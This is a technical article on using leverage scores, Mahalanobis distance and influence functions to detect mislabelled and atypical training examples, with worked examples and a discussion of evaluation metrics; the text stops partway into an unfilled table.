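# Leverage scores and self-influence as detectors of mislabelled and atypical training examples

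## Wrong labels, unusual examples and how a detector is scored

Researchers compute leverage scores and self-influence for each example in a machine-learning training set, mostly to find wrong labels. Leverage measures how far an example's inputs lie from the rest of the data. Self-influence measures how strongly an example affects a trained model's error on that same example. Both ideas come from 1970s statistics.

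Wrong labels are common. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, attribute them to human error, ambiguous data and automated labelling, and note that even standard image collections such as CIFAR and ImageNet contain them. Checking every label by hand is slow and expensive. A score ranks the examples so a person with limited time can start with the most suspicious. How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes in the data and on what else there looks unusual.

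### Examples, models and losses

A training example is an input paired with a label. In a collection of animal photographs, each input is a photograph, stored as a list of pixel values, and its label is a class such as "cat" or "dog". A model is a formula that turns an input into a prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. A classifier is a model that outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions match the recorded labels as closely as possible, on average over the training set.

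The loss measures the mismatch between the model's prediction for a single example and its recorded label. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training minimises the average loss over the recorded labels, so a wrong label affects the parameters just as a right one does.

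The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter increases slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. A small enough step against the gradient for one example reduces the loss on that example.

A feature vector is a list of numbers that describes an input. For a house, it might hold the floor area and the year of construction. A neural network, a model built from successive layers of calculation, computes its own feature vectors, and researchers often use the one that enters the last layer. Similar inputs tend to have feature vectors that lie close together.

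### When a label counts as wrong

In the simple case, each input has one true class. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) treats the true class as a function of the input, and a label is wrong if it differs from the class that function gives. For example, a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is mislabelled.

Other inputs could reasonably belong to more than one class. *Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement* (2023) describes an ImageNet picture that some annotators called a sports car and others a convertible, and pictures that could show a seashore or a lakeside. The paper counts these as mislabelled, although the annotators may not have made a mistake. The truth for such an input is a probability for each class, so there is no single true class to compare the label with.

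A definition of a wrong label therefore needs a threshold. George and colleagues imagine an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%, and an example that carries the second label. The label could be a mistake, or it could be correct, as when one patient in a hundred with the same symptoms has the rarer disease. They choose a cut-off and count a label as wrong when its true probability falls below it. The rare diagnosis then counts as wrong with a cut-off of 5% but not with one of 0.5%. The choice of cut-off depends on the model's purpose. One that discards rare labels suits a model meant to predict the common classes, but George and colleagues warn that it may be a poor choice where under-represented cases matter most.

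The probability in this definition is the true one, not the model's estimate. Since nobody knows it, detection methods use a score meant only to rank examples in the same order as the true probabilities would.

Research on language data separates the two cases by the annotator's reasons. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, reserve "annotation error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, and regard disagreement over an ambiguous item as legitimate. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, turned this distinction into a test. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. A month or more later they judged all the reasons, including their own, with names removed. A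 label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason. Of 878 distinct labels, 129 were errors by this test. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per pair, which means legitimate disagreement was common.

### Four regions of the data

Recognising a wrong label from the data alone depends on the training examples near the mislabelled one. George and colleagues divide the input space into regions by whether the training set has many or few examples there, and whether those examples belong to one class or several.

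| | One class | Mixed classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Many similar examples** | A different label is wrong | The input is ambiguous, and neither label is wrong |
| **Few similar examples** | A different label is probably wrong, on thin evidence | A class boundary, a true mixture or a wrong label: the data cannot settle which |

An example is ambiguous if two or more classes have a substantial probability given its input. A single "dog" label stands out among a thousand similar photographs of cats, but if a thousand similar photographs of cars are split evenly between "sports car" and "convertible", the split is evidence that both labels are acceptable.

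Label errors are harder to detect in sparse regions. If three photographs of an unusual breed are all labelled "dog", that may be the true class, or three may be too few to reveal a second class. If two are labelled "dog" and one "wolf", the third could be mislabelled or could be the only wolf in the collection. George and colleagues expect detection methods to fail in such regions without further assumptions.

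An atypical example is unlike most of the training data, whether or not its label is right. Rare but correctly labelled examples are a problem for any detector, because they can look like mistakes and are often worth keeping. According to earlier work cited by George and colleagues, these "exceptions" account for the last few percent of accuracy in the best classifiers.

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, use "atypical" more narrowly, for rare inputs that the normal source of the data does produce, such as an object photographed from an odd angle. They define outliers as inputs that source would never produce, such as a picture of a dog in a collection of handwritten digits. Both lie far from the rest of the data, so distance alone cannot separate them. Outliers are candidates for removal, while atypical examples may be a reason to collect more like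 them.

### Random and systematic label noise

Label noise means wrong labels. It is random when the errors occur by chance, independently of the input. In the standard experiment, researchers take a clean dataset with ten classes, pick 10% of the examples at random, and replace each label with one of the other nine, all equally likely. Some experiments choose the new label from all the classes, including the original, so the true share of wrong labels is smaller than the stated rate. With two classes and a stated rate of 30%, only about 15% of the labels end up wrong.

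Systematic label noise follows a pattern. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, gives the example of a less experienced radiologist at a medical centre that mainly serves one population group, so that diagnostic errors disproportionately affect that group. Errors can also be more common between some classes than others. Seedat and colleagues point out that an annotator is more likely to mislabel a car as a truck than as a dog.

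Human errors look more like the second kind. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, made by having paid workers relabel the training images of two well-known collections of small photographs. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 9.0% and 40.2% of the CIFAR-10N labels are wrong, depending on which version of the workers' answers is used. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels name a class from the same broader group as the true one. Each group holds five of the 100 classes, so only about 4% of random errors would stay within the true class's group.

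Much research nevertheless assumes that labels are flipped at random, or in a way that depends only on the class. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes this assumption to a poor understanding of how real annotation errors arise. Convenience must play a part too, since researchers who plant the errors know where they are. Good results on random flips may not carry over to errors that follow a pattern. George and colleagues found no clear correlation between how well detecting and removing suspect examples worked on random flips and how well it worked on errors from imperfect automatic labelling rules.

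### From a score to a ranking

A detector gives every example a score, with higher scores meaning greater suspicion. A person inspects the examples in order, from the highest score to the lowest, until time or money runs out. Only the ranking affects the result, not the absolute size of the scores. Examples with equal scores fall in an arbitrary order, so, as Pickler and colleagues observe, a detector does no better than chance within a tie.

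A ranking of ten examples, with wrong labels in positions 2 and 5, is enough to show the usual measures:

- **Precision at *k*** is the share of the first *k* examples that are mislabelled. Here precision at 5 is two out of five, or 40%.
- **Top-fraction recall** is the share of all wrong labels that turn up in a given top fraction of the ranking. The top 20% holds one of the two, so the recall is 50%.
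- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Two wrong and eight right labels make 16 pairs. The example in position 2 ranks above seven correct ones and the example in position 5 above five, which gives 12 out of 16, or 0.75. A random ranking averages 0.5 and a perfect one reaches 1.
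- **Average precision** is the mean of the precision at each position where a wrong label appears. Here that is the mean of 1/2 and 2/5, or 0.45. It approximates the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list than AUROC does. If the wrong label in position 2 moves up to position 1, AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.81 and average precision from 0.45 to 0.70. If the wrong label in position 5 moves up to position 4 instead, AUROC rises by the same amount, but average precision rises only to 0.50. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that correcting any neighbouring pair in the wrong order adds the same amount to AUROC, but adds more to average precision the higher the pair is in the list.

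### Fifty thousand examples, five thousand wrong labels

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples and 5,000 (10%) are mislabelled. An inspector has time to check 10,000 examples, the top 20% of the ranking.

If the ranking is random, those 10,000 examples contain about 1,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels. Recall is then about 20%, the fraction of the dataset inspected, and precision is about 10%, the fraction of the dataset that is mislabelled. If the ranking is perfect, all 5,000 wrong labels are in the top 10%. Precision in the top 20% is then 50%, the maximum for any detector, because only 5,000 of the 10,000 examples can be mislabelled.

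One identity connects these figures, and Li and colleagues use a form of it to estimate how many labels are wrong:

precision × fraction inspected = recall × share of wrong labels

Both sides equal the number of wrong labels found, divided by the size of the dataset. The equation converts one published figure into another. For example, *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) reports a top-20% recall of 94.1% in an experiment of exactly this size. That means precision was 47%, close to the ceiling, and about 5,300 of the 10,000 inspections were false alarms.

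The identity also shows why Pickler and colleagues compare detectors after inspecting a fraction of the data equal to the fraction that is mislabelled. At that point precision equals recall, a perfect detector scores 100% on both, and any shortfall from 100% is the fraction of wrong labels the detector missed. The drawback is that outside an experiment nobody knows in advance how much of the data is mislabelled.

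### High AUROC and many false alarms

AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled example above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so it does not depend on how common wrong labels are. This makes it convenient for comparing datasets but misleading about how much work an inspector faces.

An AUROC of 0.97 means that, on average, 3% of the correctly labelled examples rank above a mislabelled one. If 5,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, that is 1,350 examples, which is tolerable with so many wrong labels to find. If only 50 labels are wrong, the same AUROC means that about 1,500 correctly labelled examples rank above a mislabelled one on average.

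The same thing happens at a fixed cut-off. Take a detector that flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.98. In a dataset of 10,000 examples it would do as follows:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
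| 1.5% | 135 | 493 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The middle row is realistic. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that, for 150 of 10,000 images, no annotator selected the recorded label as present in the picture.

Average precision reflects the difference. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, gives an example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32, because the target class was rare. But average precision also depends on the share of wrong labels in the dataset. A random ranking scores about 0.10 when 10% of labels are wrong and about 0.01 when 1% are, so the same score can be poor in one study and good in another. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), on errors by language models, divides average precision by that random baseline. This helps, but the highest possible ratio is then 10 when 10% of labels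 are wrong and 100 when 1% are.

Average precision also has a drawback as a measure for rare errors. McDermott and colleagues show that choosing models by it can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are common, at the expense of groups where they are rare. If label noise is systematic and one hospital makes most of the mistakes, the chosen detector could rank examples well within that hospital and poorly everywhere else.

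## Leverage: how far an example lies from the rest

Leverage comes from linear regression, which predicts a numerical label, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of features. The same calculation works for two classes if one is labelled 0 and the other 1.

### The hat matrix

Put the features of *n* examples into a table X with one row per example and *p* columns, one for each parameter of the model. (From here on, *p* is a number of parameters, not a probability.) A column of ones gives the model an intercept, a constant that it adds to every prediction. The labels form a list y. The residual of an example is the difference between its observed label and the model's prediction for it. Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, chooses the parameters b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. At the minimum, a tiny change in any parameter leaves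 that sum unchanged, which gives the equation

X′(y − Xb) = 0

where X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped. If no column of X is a combination of the others, the solution is b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y. The fitted values, ŷ = Xb, are then

ŷ = Hy, with H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′

H is called the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ, or "y-hat". Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to the statistician John Tukey.

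Every fitted value is a weighted sum of all the labels, and the rows of H hold the weights. The leverage of example *i*, written *h*ᵢ, is the diagonal entry in its row: the weight of its own label in its own fitted value. If that label rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the model's prediction for the example rises by *h*ᵢ. In terms of the example's features xᵢ,

*h*ᵢ = xᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ

### Limits, average and cut-offs

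Refitting the model to its own fitted values changes nothing, so HH = H. Because H is also symmetric, *h*ᵢ equals *h*ᵢ² plus the squares of the other weights in its row. *h*ᵢ is therefore at least as large as its own square, so it must lie between 0 and 1. At a leverage of 1, all the other weights are zero and the model reproduces the label exactly. Hoaglin and Welsch write that the model in effect "dedicates a parameter to this particular observation".

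The leverages add up to *p*, so their average is *p*/*n*. This is because the diagonal of X(X′X)⁻¹X′ has the same sum as the diagonal of (X′X)⁻¹X′X, which is a *p*-by-*p* table with ones on the diagonal. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest, from experience, looking more closely at any example with leverage above 2*p*/*n*. Mahoney (2011), in *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data*, describes the usual practice as flagging examples at two or three times the average. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and they stop working when there are many parameters. If *p* is more than half of *n*, no example can reach 2*p*/*n*, because it is above 1 and leverage is at most 1.

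### Five points on a line

For a straight line with an intercept, leverage reduces to

*h*ᵢ = 1/*n* + (*x*ᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(*x*ₖ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean input. Take five examples with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Their mean is 4, and their squared distances from it add up to 50.

| Input | Squared distance from the mean | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
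| 10 | 36 | 0.92 |

The leverages add up to 2, one for the intercept and one for the slope. The leverage of the example at 10 exceeds the cut-off of 2*p*/*n*, which is 0.8 here. The stricter cut-off, 3*p*/*n*, is 1.2, so it can't flag anything in a dataset this small. Raising the label at 10 by 1 raises the line there by 0.92, while the same change at 4 raises the line there by only 0.20, because the neighbouring labels also affect its height.

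### Mahalanobis distance

With several features, distance from the mean has to allow for their different scales and for the way they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance does this. Its square is

MD² = (x − x̄)′S⁻¹(x − x̄)

where S is the covariance matrix, a table of how widely each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. For a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. SAS's *Diagnostic Plots for Robust Regression*, a software manual, takes the link with leverage from Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990). For a model with an intercept,

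*h*ᵢ = 1/*n* + MDᵢ²/(*n* − 1)

so the two measures rank examples identically. For the input 10 above, the variance is 12.5, MD² is 36/12.5 = 2.88, and the leverage is 0.2 + 2.88/4 = 0.92.

Hoaglin and Welsch illustrate leverage with ten wooden beams, using density and moisture content to predict strength. Beam 4 is the only one that is both light and dry, although neither its density nor its moisture content is extreme. Its leverage is 0.604, just over the cut-off of 0.6. A plot would show this at once with two features but might not with twenty, so leverage is most useful when there are many features.

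### No label in the formula

The formula for *h*ᵢ uses the features of every example but no labels, so changing the labels would not change any example's leverage.

Beam 6 has the lowest leverage of the ten beams, 0.148, because it lies near the middle of the data. Yet its measured strength is further from the fitted value than any other beam's. Someone looking for suspect labels by checking the beams from highest leverage to lowest would reach it last.

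If the inputs are fixed and the labels to flip are chosen purely at random, the expected AUROC of leverage as a detector of mislabelled examples is exactly 0.5. The mislabelled examples are then a random sample of all the examples, so their leverages have the same distribution as the rest. Suppose one label in the five-point dataset is wrong. If it belongs to the point at 10, leverage ranks that point first and AUROC is 1. If it belongs to the point at 1, 2, 3 or 4, AUROC is 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, respectively. The five cases are equally likely, so the average AUROC is 0.5.

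The AUROC from a single experiment will vary around that average, but not by much in a large dataset. With 5,000 random flips among 50,000 examples, its standard deviation is about 0.004. A result of 0.55 would therefore be strong evidence that the errors were related to the inputs, or that the features depended partly on the labels. The second can happen with a neural network, which learns its features by training on the labels.

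Systematic label noise can raise or lower AUROC. If annotators make most of their mistakes on unusual inputs, mislabelled examples will tend to have high leverage. If they make most of them on routine cases that they hurry through, the mistakes will rank below average in leverage. In both cases the score reflects where errors tend to occur and gives no evidence about whether a particular label is right.

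### What high leverage does pick out

An example with high leverage has unusual inputs. The cause can be a faulty sensor, a misplaced decimal point, an input from the wrong source, or a rare but genuine case. *PCA leverage* (2015) uses leverage to find outlying brain scans in functional magnetic resonance imaging, with each scan treated as an example.

Leverage detects corrupted inputs only when the corruption moves them far from the other examples, as when a height of 1.75 metres is recorded as 1,750. In *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models*, McWilliams, Krummenacher and colleagues (2014) simulated features with a standard deviation of 1 and corrupted 30% of the examples by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The corrupted and clean examples had very similar distributions of leverage, and the paper concludes that leverage alone cannot identify such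 corruption. Noise of that size raises an example's expected squared distance from the centre by only 16%, which is easy to miss if the clean examples already differ by more than that.

The usual cut-offs can also flag far too many items. Mahoney computed leverage for the words in a table of word counts from the emails of the energy company Enron, using the table's ten main dimensions of variation. The top word scored nearly 100 times the average, and a huge number of words exceeded twice the average. Most words appear in few emails, so a high score need not mean that anything is wrong. The cut-offs suit data that form a single compact cloud, unlike word counts.

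Leverage can also be low in thinly covered regions, because it measures distance from the centre of the data, and a gap can lie at the centre. Suppose four examples have the input 0, four have the input 10 and one has the input 5. The example at 5 has no neighbours, but it lies exactly at the mean, so its leverage is only 0.11, compared with 0.24 for each of the others.

### Ridge leverage and kernels

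Ordinary leverage fails when there are at least as many features (*p*) as examples (*n*). If *p* equals *n* and no column is redundant, the model can fit every label exactly and every leverage is 1. If *p* is larger than *n*, X′X has no inverse and the formula is undefined. Feature vectors from neural networks often have hundreds or thousands of entries, so this matters in practice.

Ridge regression avoids the problem with a penalty: it minimises the sum of squared residuals plus λ times the sum of squared parameters, where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The leverage becomes

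*h*ᵢ(λ) = xᵢ′(X′X + λI)⁻¹xᵢ

where I is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty has little effect in directions where the data vary a lot and nearly removes those where they hardly vary. The scores now add up to less than *p*. *Recursive Sampling for the Nyström Method* (2016) calls their sum the "effective dimension", roughly the number of parameters that the penalty leaves free.

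The ranking depends on λ, so a ridge leverage score means little unless the analyst also reports λ. When λ is very small, *h*ᵢ(λ) is close to ordinary leverage, where that exists. When λ is very large, *h*ᵢ(λ) is close to the squared length of the feature vector divided by λ, so the ranking depends on length alone.

The same scores are the diagonal entries of K(K + λI)⁻¹, where K = XX′ holds a measure of similarity for each pair of examples. *Faster Low-Rank Approximation and Kernel Ridge Regression via the Block-Nyström Method* (2025) defines them this way. Because this form needs only the similarities, an analyst can fill K using a kernel, a function that returns the similarity of two inputs, even if it corresponds to infinitely many features. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

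Leverage computed with a kernel can detect the gap that ordinary leverage missed. Suppose the kernel for the nine examples at 0, 5 and 10 is a Gaussian narrow enough to be almost 0 for inputs that are 5 apart. The ridge leverage of an example is then 1/(*m* + λ), where *m* is the number of examples at the same input, including itself. With λ = 1, the lone example scores 0.5 and each of the others 0.2, so the lone example now ranks first. Kernel leverage measures how few neighbours an example has, but it still doesn't use the labels.

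### Leverage in logistic regression

Most classifiers do not use least squares. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier for two classes, converts a weighted sum of features into a fitted probability *q* that the label is 1. Pregibon (1981) extended leverage to this model with a weighted hat matrix, which Rodríguez gives as

H = W^½X(X′WX)⁻¹X′W^½

Here W is a diagonal matrix of weights, with *w*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) for an example with a single yes-or-no label. The leverage of an example is its weight *w*ᵢ times a squared distance, xᵢ′(X′WX)⁻¹xᵢ.

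The weight is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when *q* is 0.99. At the same squared distance, an example that the model predicts with 50% confidence therefore has about 25 times the leverage of one that it predicts with 99% confidence. An example with very unusual inputs can have low leverage if the model's prediction for it is confident enough. Newsom (2025) warns in *Diagnostics* that other measures built from leverage have the same distortion at extreme probabilities.

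The labels now affect leverage through the fitted probabilities. Where wrong labels are common, these probabilities move towards 0.5 and the weights rise, for both correctly labelled and mislabelled examples. The exact argument for an AUROC of 0.5 therefore no longer applies. But *q*(1 − *q*) is the same for *q* = 0.9 as for *q* = 0.1, and once the model is fitted, leverage does not depend on whether an example's label matches its prediction. An example with *q* = 0.9 has the same leverage whether its recorded label is 1 or 0.

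### Outliers that hide one another

Leverage measures distance from a centre that the outliers themselves help to determine. A group of them shifts the mean towards itself and inflates the covariance, so that each member looks less unusual. Statisticians call this masking. It takes only one more example at 10 to produce it in the five-point dataset:

| Examples at 10 | Leverage of each example at 10 | Leverage at 1 | Cut-off 2*p*/*n* |
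|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Three | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

With two examples at 10, neither reaches the cut-off. With three, the example at 1 has more leverage than any of the three. In general, if *k* examples share the same input, none can have leverage above 1/*k*. Each one's leverage *h* is also its weight in the others' fitted values, so *h* must be at least *kh*². Near-duplicates, which are common in large collections, therefore mask one another almost completely.

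Rousseeuw and van Zomeren responded by measuring distance from the majority of the data instead of from all of it. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, review a widely used method for this. The analyst chooses a subset size, at least half of the examples, and looks for the most compact subset of that size, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The mean and covariance of this subset, with some corrections, replace the ordinary ones in the Mahalanobis formula. Trying every subset would take too long, so the standard algorithm starts from many small random subsets. It repeatedly computes the distances, keeps the nearest examples and recomputes the mean and covariance, and none of these steps can make the subset less compact.

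In the dataset with three examples at 10, the most compact four of the seven inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The input 10 lies 5.8 of their standard deviations from their mean, before any corrections. Its ordinary distance, which uses the mean and standard deviation of all seven inputs, is 1.0. Real data can show the same contrast. Hubert and colleagues examined 59 Italian wines described by 13 chemical measurements and found that seven stood out clearly by robust distance, while the classical distances flagged none.

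The method cannot work if most examples are outliers. Hubert and colleagues recommend at least five examples per feature, which rules out the basic version for many neural-network features. They also say that the usual cut-off often flags too many examples. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) recomputes leverage from the compact subset and notes that sound examples with unusual inputs also get large values, so the procedure may delete some of them.

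Rousseeuw and van Zomeren therefore plotted each example's robust distance against its residual from a robust regression, which outliers cannot pull far off course. An example with unusual inputs is a "good leverage point" if its residual is small and a "bad" one if its residual is large. A "vertical outlier" has ordinary inputs and a large residual. A typical example with a wrong label usually falls in this last group, where neither ordinary nor robust distance would detect it.

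### Sampling that favours high leverage

A separate line of research uses leverage for the opposite purpose, to decide which examples to keep. When a dataset is too large to use in full, one can fit the model to a sample. A uniform sample of the five points may well omit the one at 10. A fitted slope is less precise when the inputs are less spread out. Without that point, the squared distances from the mean add up to 5 instead of 50, and the variance of the slope is ten times larger.

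Leverage-score sampling makes such omissions less likely. As Mahoney describes it, the method draws examples at random with probabilities equal to their leverages divided by *p*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the five-point dataset, the example at 10 has a 46% chance at each draw and the one at 4 has a 10% chance. The method then weights each sampled example's squared error in inverse proportion to that example's probability, so that unusual examples do not count too heavily in the fit. A sample size proportional to *p* log *p*/ε² is enough to ensure, with high probability, that the fit's error on the full dataset, measured as the square root of the sum of squared residuals, is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. This holds for any inputs and any labels.

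Computing exact leverages takes about as long as the full fit, so the method relies on quick estimates such as those in *Fast approximation of matrix coherence and statistical leverage* (2011). *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014) extended the idea to kernels, where the table K has *n*² entries and estimation saves more time.

Mahoney's *Algorithmic and Statistical Perspectives on Large-Scale Data Analysis* (2010) points out that these samplers favour the examples that an analyst looking for errors would investigate. Mahoney explains that the guarantee assumes every row of the data is reliable, and that a high-leverage example may be especially informative if it is not an error. He describes a genetic study in which researchers ranked 9,160 DNA markers by leverage, computed here for the columns of the table. The top 50 markers, which an analyst might have discarded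 as suspect outliers, were the most useful ones and were enough to assign every individual to the right one of nine populations.

Ma, Mahoney and Yu (2013), however, found in *A Statistical Perspective on Algorithmic Leveraging* that neither leverage sampling nor uniform sampling is always more accurate at estimating the true parameters. Leverage sampling rarely draws an example with tiny leverage, but gives it a very large weight when it does, which can make the estimate unstable. Mixing the leverage probabilities with uniform ones reduces this problem. For kernel ridge regression, *Fast Statistical Leverage Score Approximation in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2021) reports that uniform sampling can be preferable when inputs have many dimensions, because leverage sampling then brings little benefit.

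Keeping high-leverage examples is harder to justify if some rows are corrupt. McWilliams and colleagues instead sampled each example with probability inversely proportional to its influence on the fit, which depends on the residual as well as the leverage. They used 13,000 airline flights as training data to predict the delays of the next 5,000. With samples of more than 3,000 flights, their method predicted better than least squares fitted to all 13,000.

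## Self-influence: leverage combined with disagreement over the label

An example's leverage is the same whether its label is right or wrong. Self-influence also depends on the label, because it combines leverage with the model's error on the example. In linear regression it is the squared residual times the leverage, and a similar product approximates it for the last layer of a neural network.

The definition of self-influence starts from the effect of giving one training example a little more weight, and leverage does not appear in it. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions, which measure such effects, in 1974. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, using them, among other things, to find flipped labels in a collection of emails.

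### Giving one example more weight

Let Lₖ(θ) be the loss on example *k* when the model has parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the total loss over the training set. To find the influence of example *i*, raise its weight in the total from 1 to 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, and minimise again. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters θ(ε) satisfy

Σₖ∇Lₖ(θ(ε)) + ε∇Lᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0

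where ∇ stands for the gradient. The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term changes because the parameters move. Its rate of change is H times dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The second term contributes g = ∇Lᵢ(θ̂), the gradient of the loss on example *i*. Therefore H(dθ/dε) + g = 0, and

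dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g

This is the influence function for the parameters. Without H⁻¹, the parameters would move in the direction that reduces the loss on example *i* fastest. H⁻¹ lengthens the movement in directions where the total loss is nearly flat and shortens it where the loss curves sharply. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training examples. If the movement barely raises their loss, a little extra weight on example *i* shifts the parameters a long way.

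The change in the loss on example *i* itself follows from the chain rule:

dLᵢ/dε = g′(dθ/dε) = −g′H⁻¹g

The derivation requires the loss to be twice differentiable and the total loss to curve upwards in every direction at θ̂, since otherwise H may have no inverse. Linear regression without redundant features and logistic regression with a ridge penalty meet both conditions, but neural networks generally do not.

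### Sign and scale

The quantity −g′H⁻¹g is never positive, because extra weight on an example can only lower the loss on it or leave it unchanged. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so in their notation the most self-dependent example has the most negative value. Self-influence here means

g′H⁻¹g

without the minus sign, so that larger values mean more self-dependence. It also has a direct reading in terms of removal. Taking an example out changes its weight by −1, so g′H⁻¹g is the first-order estimate of how much the loss on the example would rise if the model were trained without it.

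Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, define influence as the effect of removing an example, and warn in a footnote that definitions based on upweighting have the opposite sign. Anyone who combines formulas or code from two papers should check the sign convention, because sorting by the wrong sign reverses the ranking and turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

The scale of the score also varies. Koh and Liang minimise the average loss instead of the total, which makes H smaller and the score larger by a factor of *n*, the number of examples. The ranking within a dataset stays the same, but raw scores are then not comparable across datasets of different sizes.

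### Squared residual times leverage

For least squares, take the loss on an example to be half its squared residual, ½eᵢ². Its gradient is −eᵢxᵢ, and the Hessian of the total loss is X′X. Substituting these gives

g′H⁻¹g = eᵢ² · xᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ = eᵢ²hᵢ

When the loss is half the squared residual, self-influence is the squared residual times the leverage. Using the whole squared residual as the loss doubles every score. An example scores near zero if the model predicts its label almost exactly or if its leverage is tiny, and it scores high only if its residual and leverage are both sizeable.

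Logistic regression gives a similar result. Let π be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The gradient is the feature vector multiplied by 1 − π, with a sign that depends on the label, and the Hessian is X′WX, the same table that appears in logistic leverage. Therefore

g′H⁻¹g = (1 − π)² · xᵢ′(X′WX)⁻¹xᵢ = hᵢ(1 − π)/π

The last step uses the definition of logistic leverage, which contains the factor π(1 − π), so self-influence is the leverage times the odds against the recorded label. If the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the odds against the recorded label are 1/9 when that label is 1 and 9 when it is 0, so the example's self-influence is 81 times as large with label 0 as with label 1.

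Koh and Liang checked that both factors matter by computing the influence of training images on the loss for a test image, using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the factor for the training image's own error, the formula overstated the influence of many images that the model already classified with confidence. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

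### Removing the example altogether

Removing a training example is different from slightly changing its weight. For least squares, an exact formula gives the result of removal without refitting the model.

Let *r*ᵢ be the leave-one-out residual: the difference between the label of example *i* and the prediction for it from a model fitted to all the other examples. Now put the example back, but with that prediction as its label. It lies exactly on the fit, so the fit does not change. Then change its label to the recorded one, an increase of *r*ᵢ. By the definition of leverage, the model's prediction rises by hᵢ*r*ᵢ. What remains is the ordinary residual, eᵢ = *r*ᵢ − hᵢ*r*ᵢ, so

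*r*ᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the same result with matrix algebra. The result holds unless the leverage is exactly 1, in which case the other examples do not determine a unique fit. The memorisation score for neural networks applies the same idea by comparing predictions with and without an example in training.

Cook's distance, which R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, measures the effect of removal on the predictions for all the examples. It is the sum of the squared changes in those predictions, divided by *ps*², where *p* is the number of parameters and *s*² is the sum of squared residuals divided by *n* − *p*. Removing example *i* changes the parameters by −(X′X)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), which leads to

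Dᵢ = eᵢ²hᵢ / (*ps*²(1 − hᵢ)²)

Since *ps*² is the same for every example, Cook's distance ranks examples by self-influence divided by (1 − hᵢ)². The division hardly changes the score at a leverage of 0.01. The most remote of the five points introduced earlier has a leverage of 0.92, so the division multiplies its score by 156.

### One wrong label among five points

The inputs of the five points are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Suppose the true relation is *y* = *x* and exactly one label is wrong, by 5.

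In Case A, the label at 4 is 9 instead of 4. The fitted line is *y* = *x* + 1.

| Input | Label | Residual | Self-influence | Leave-one-out residual | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
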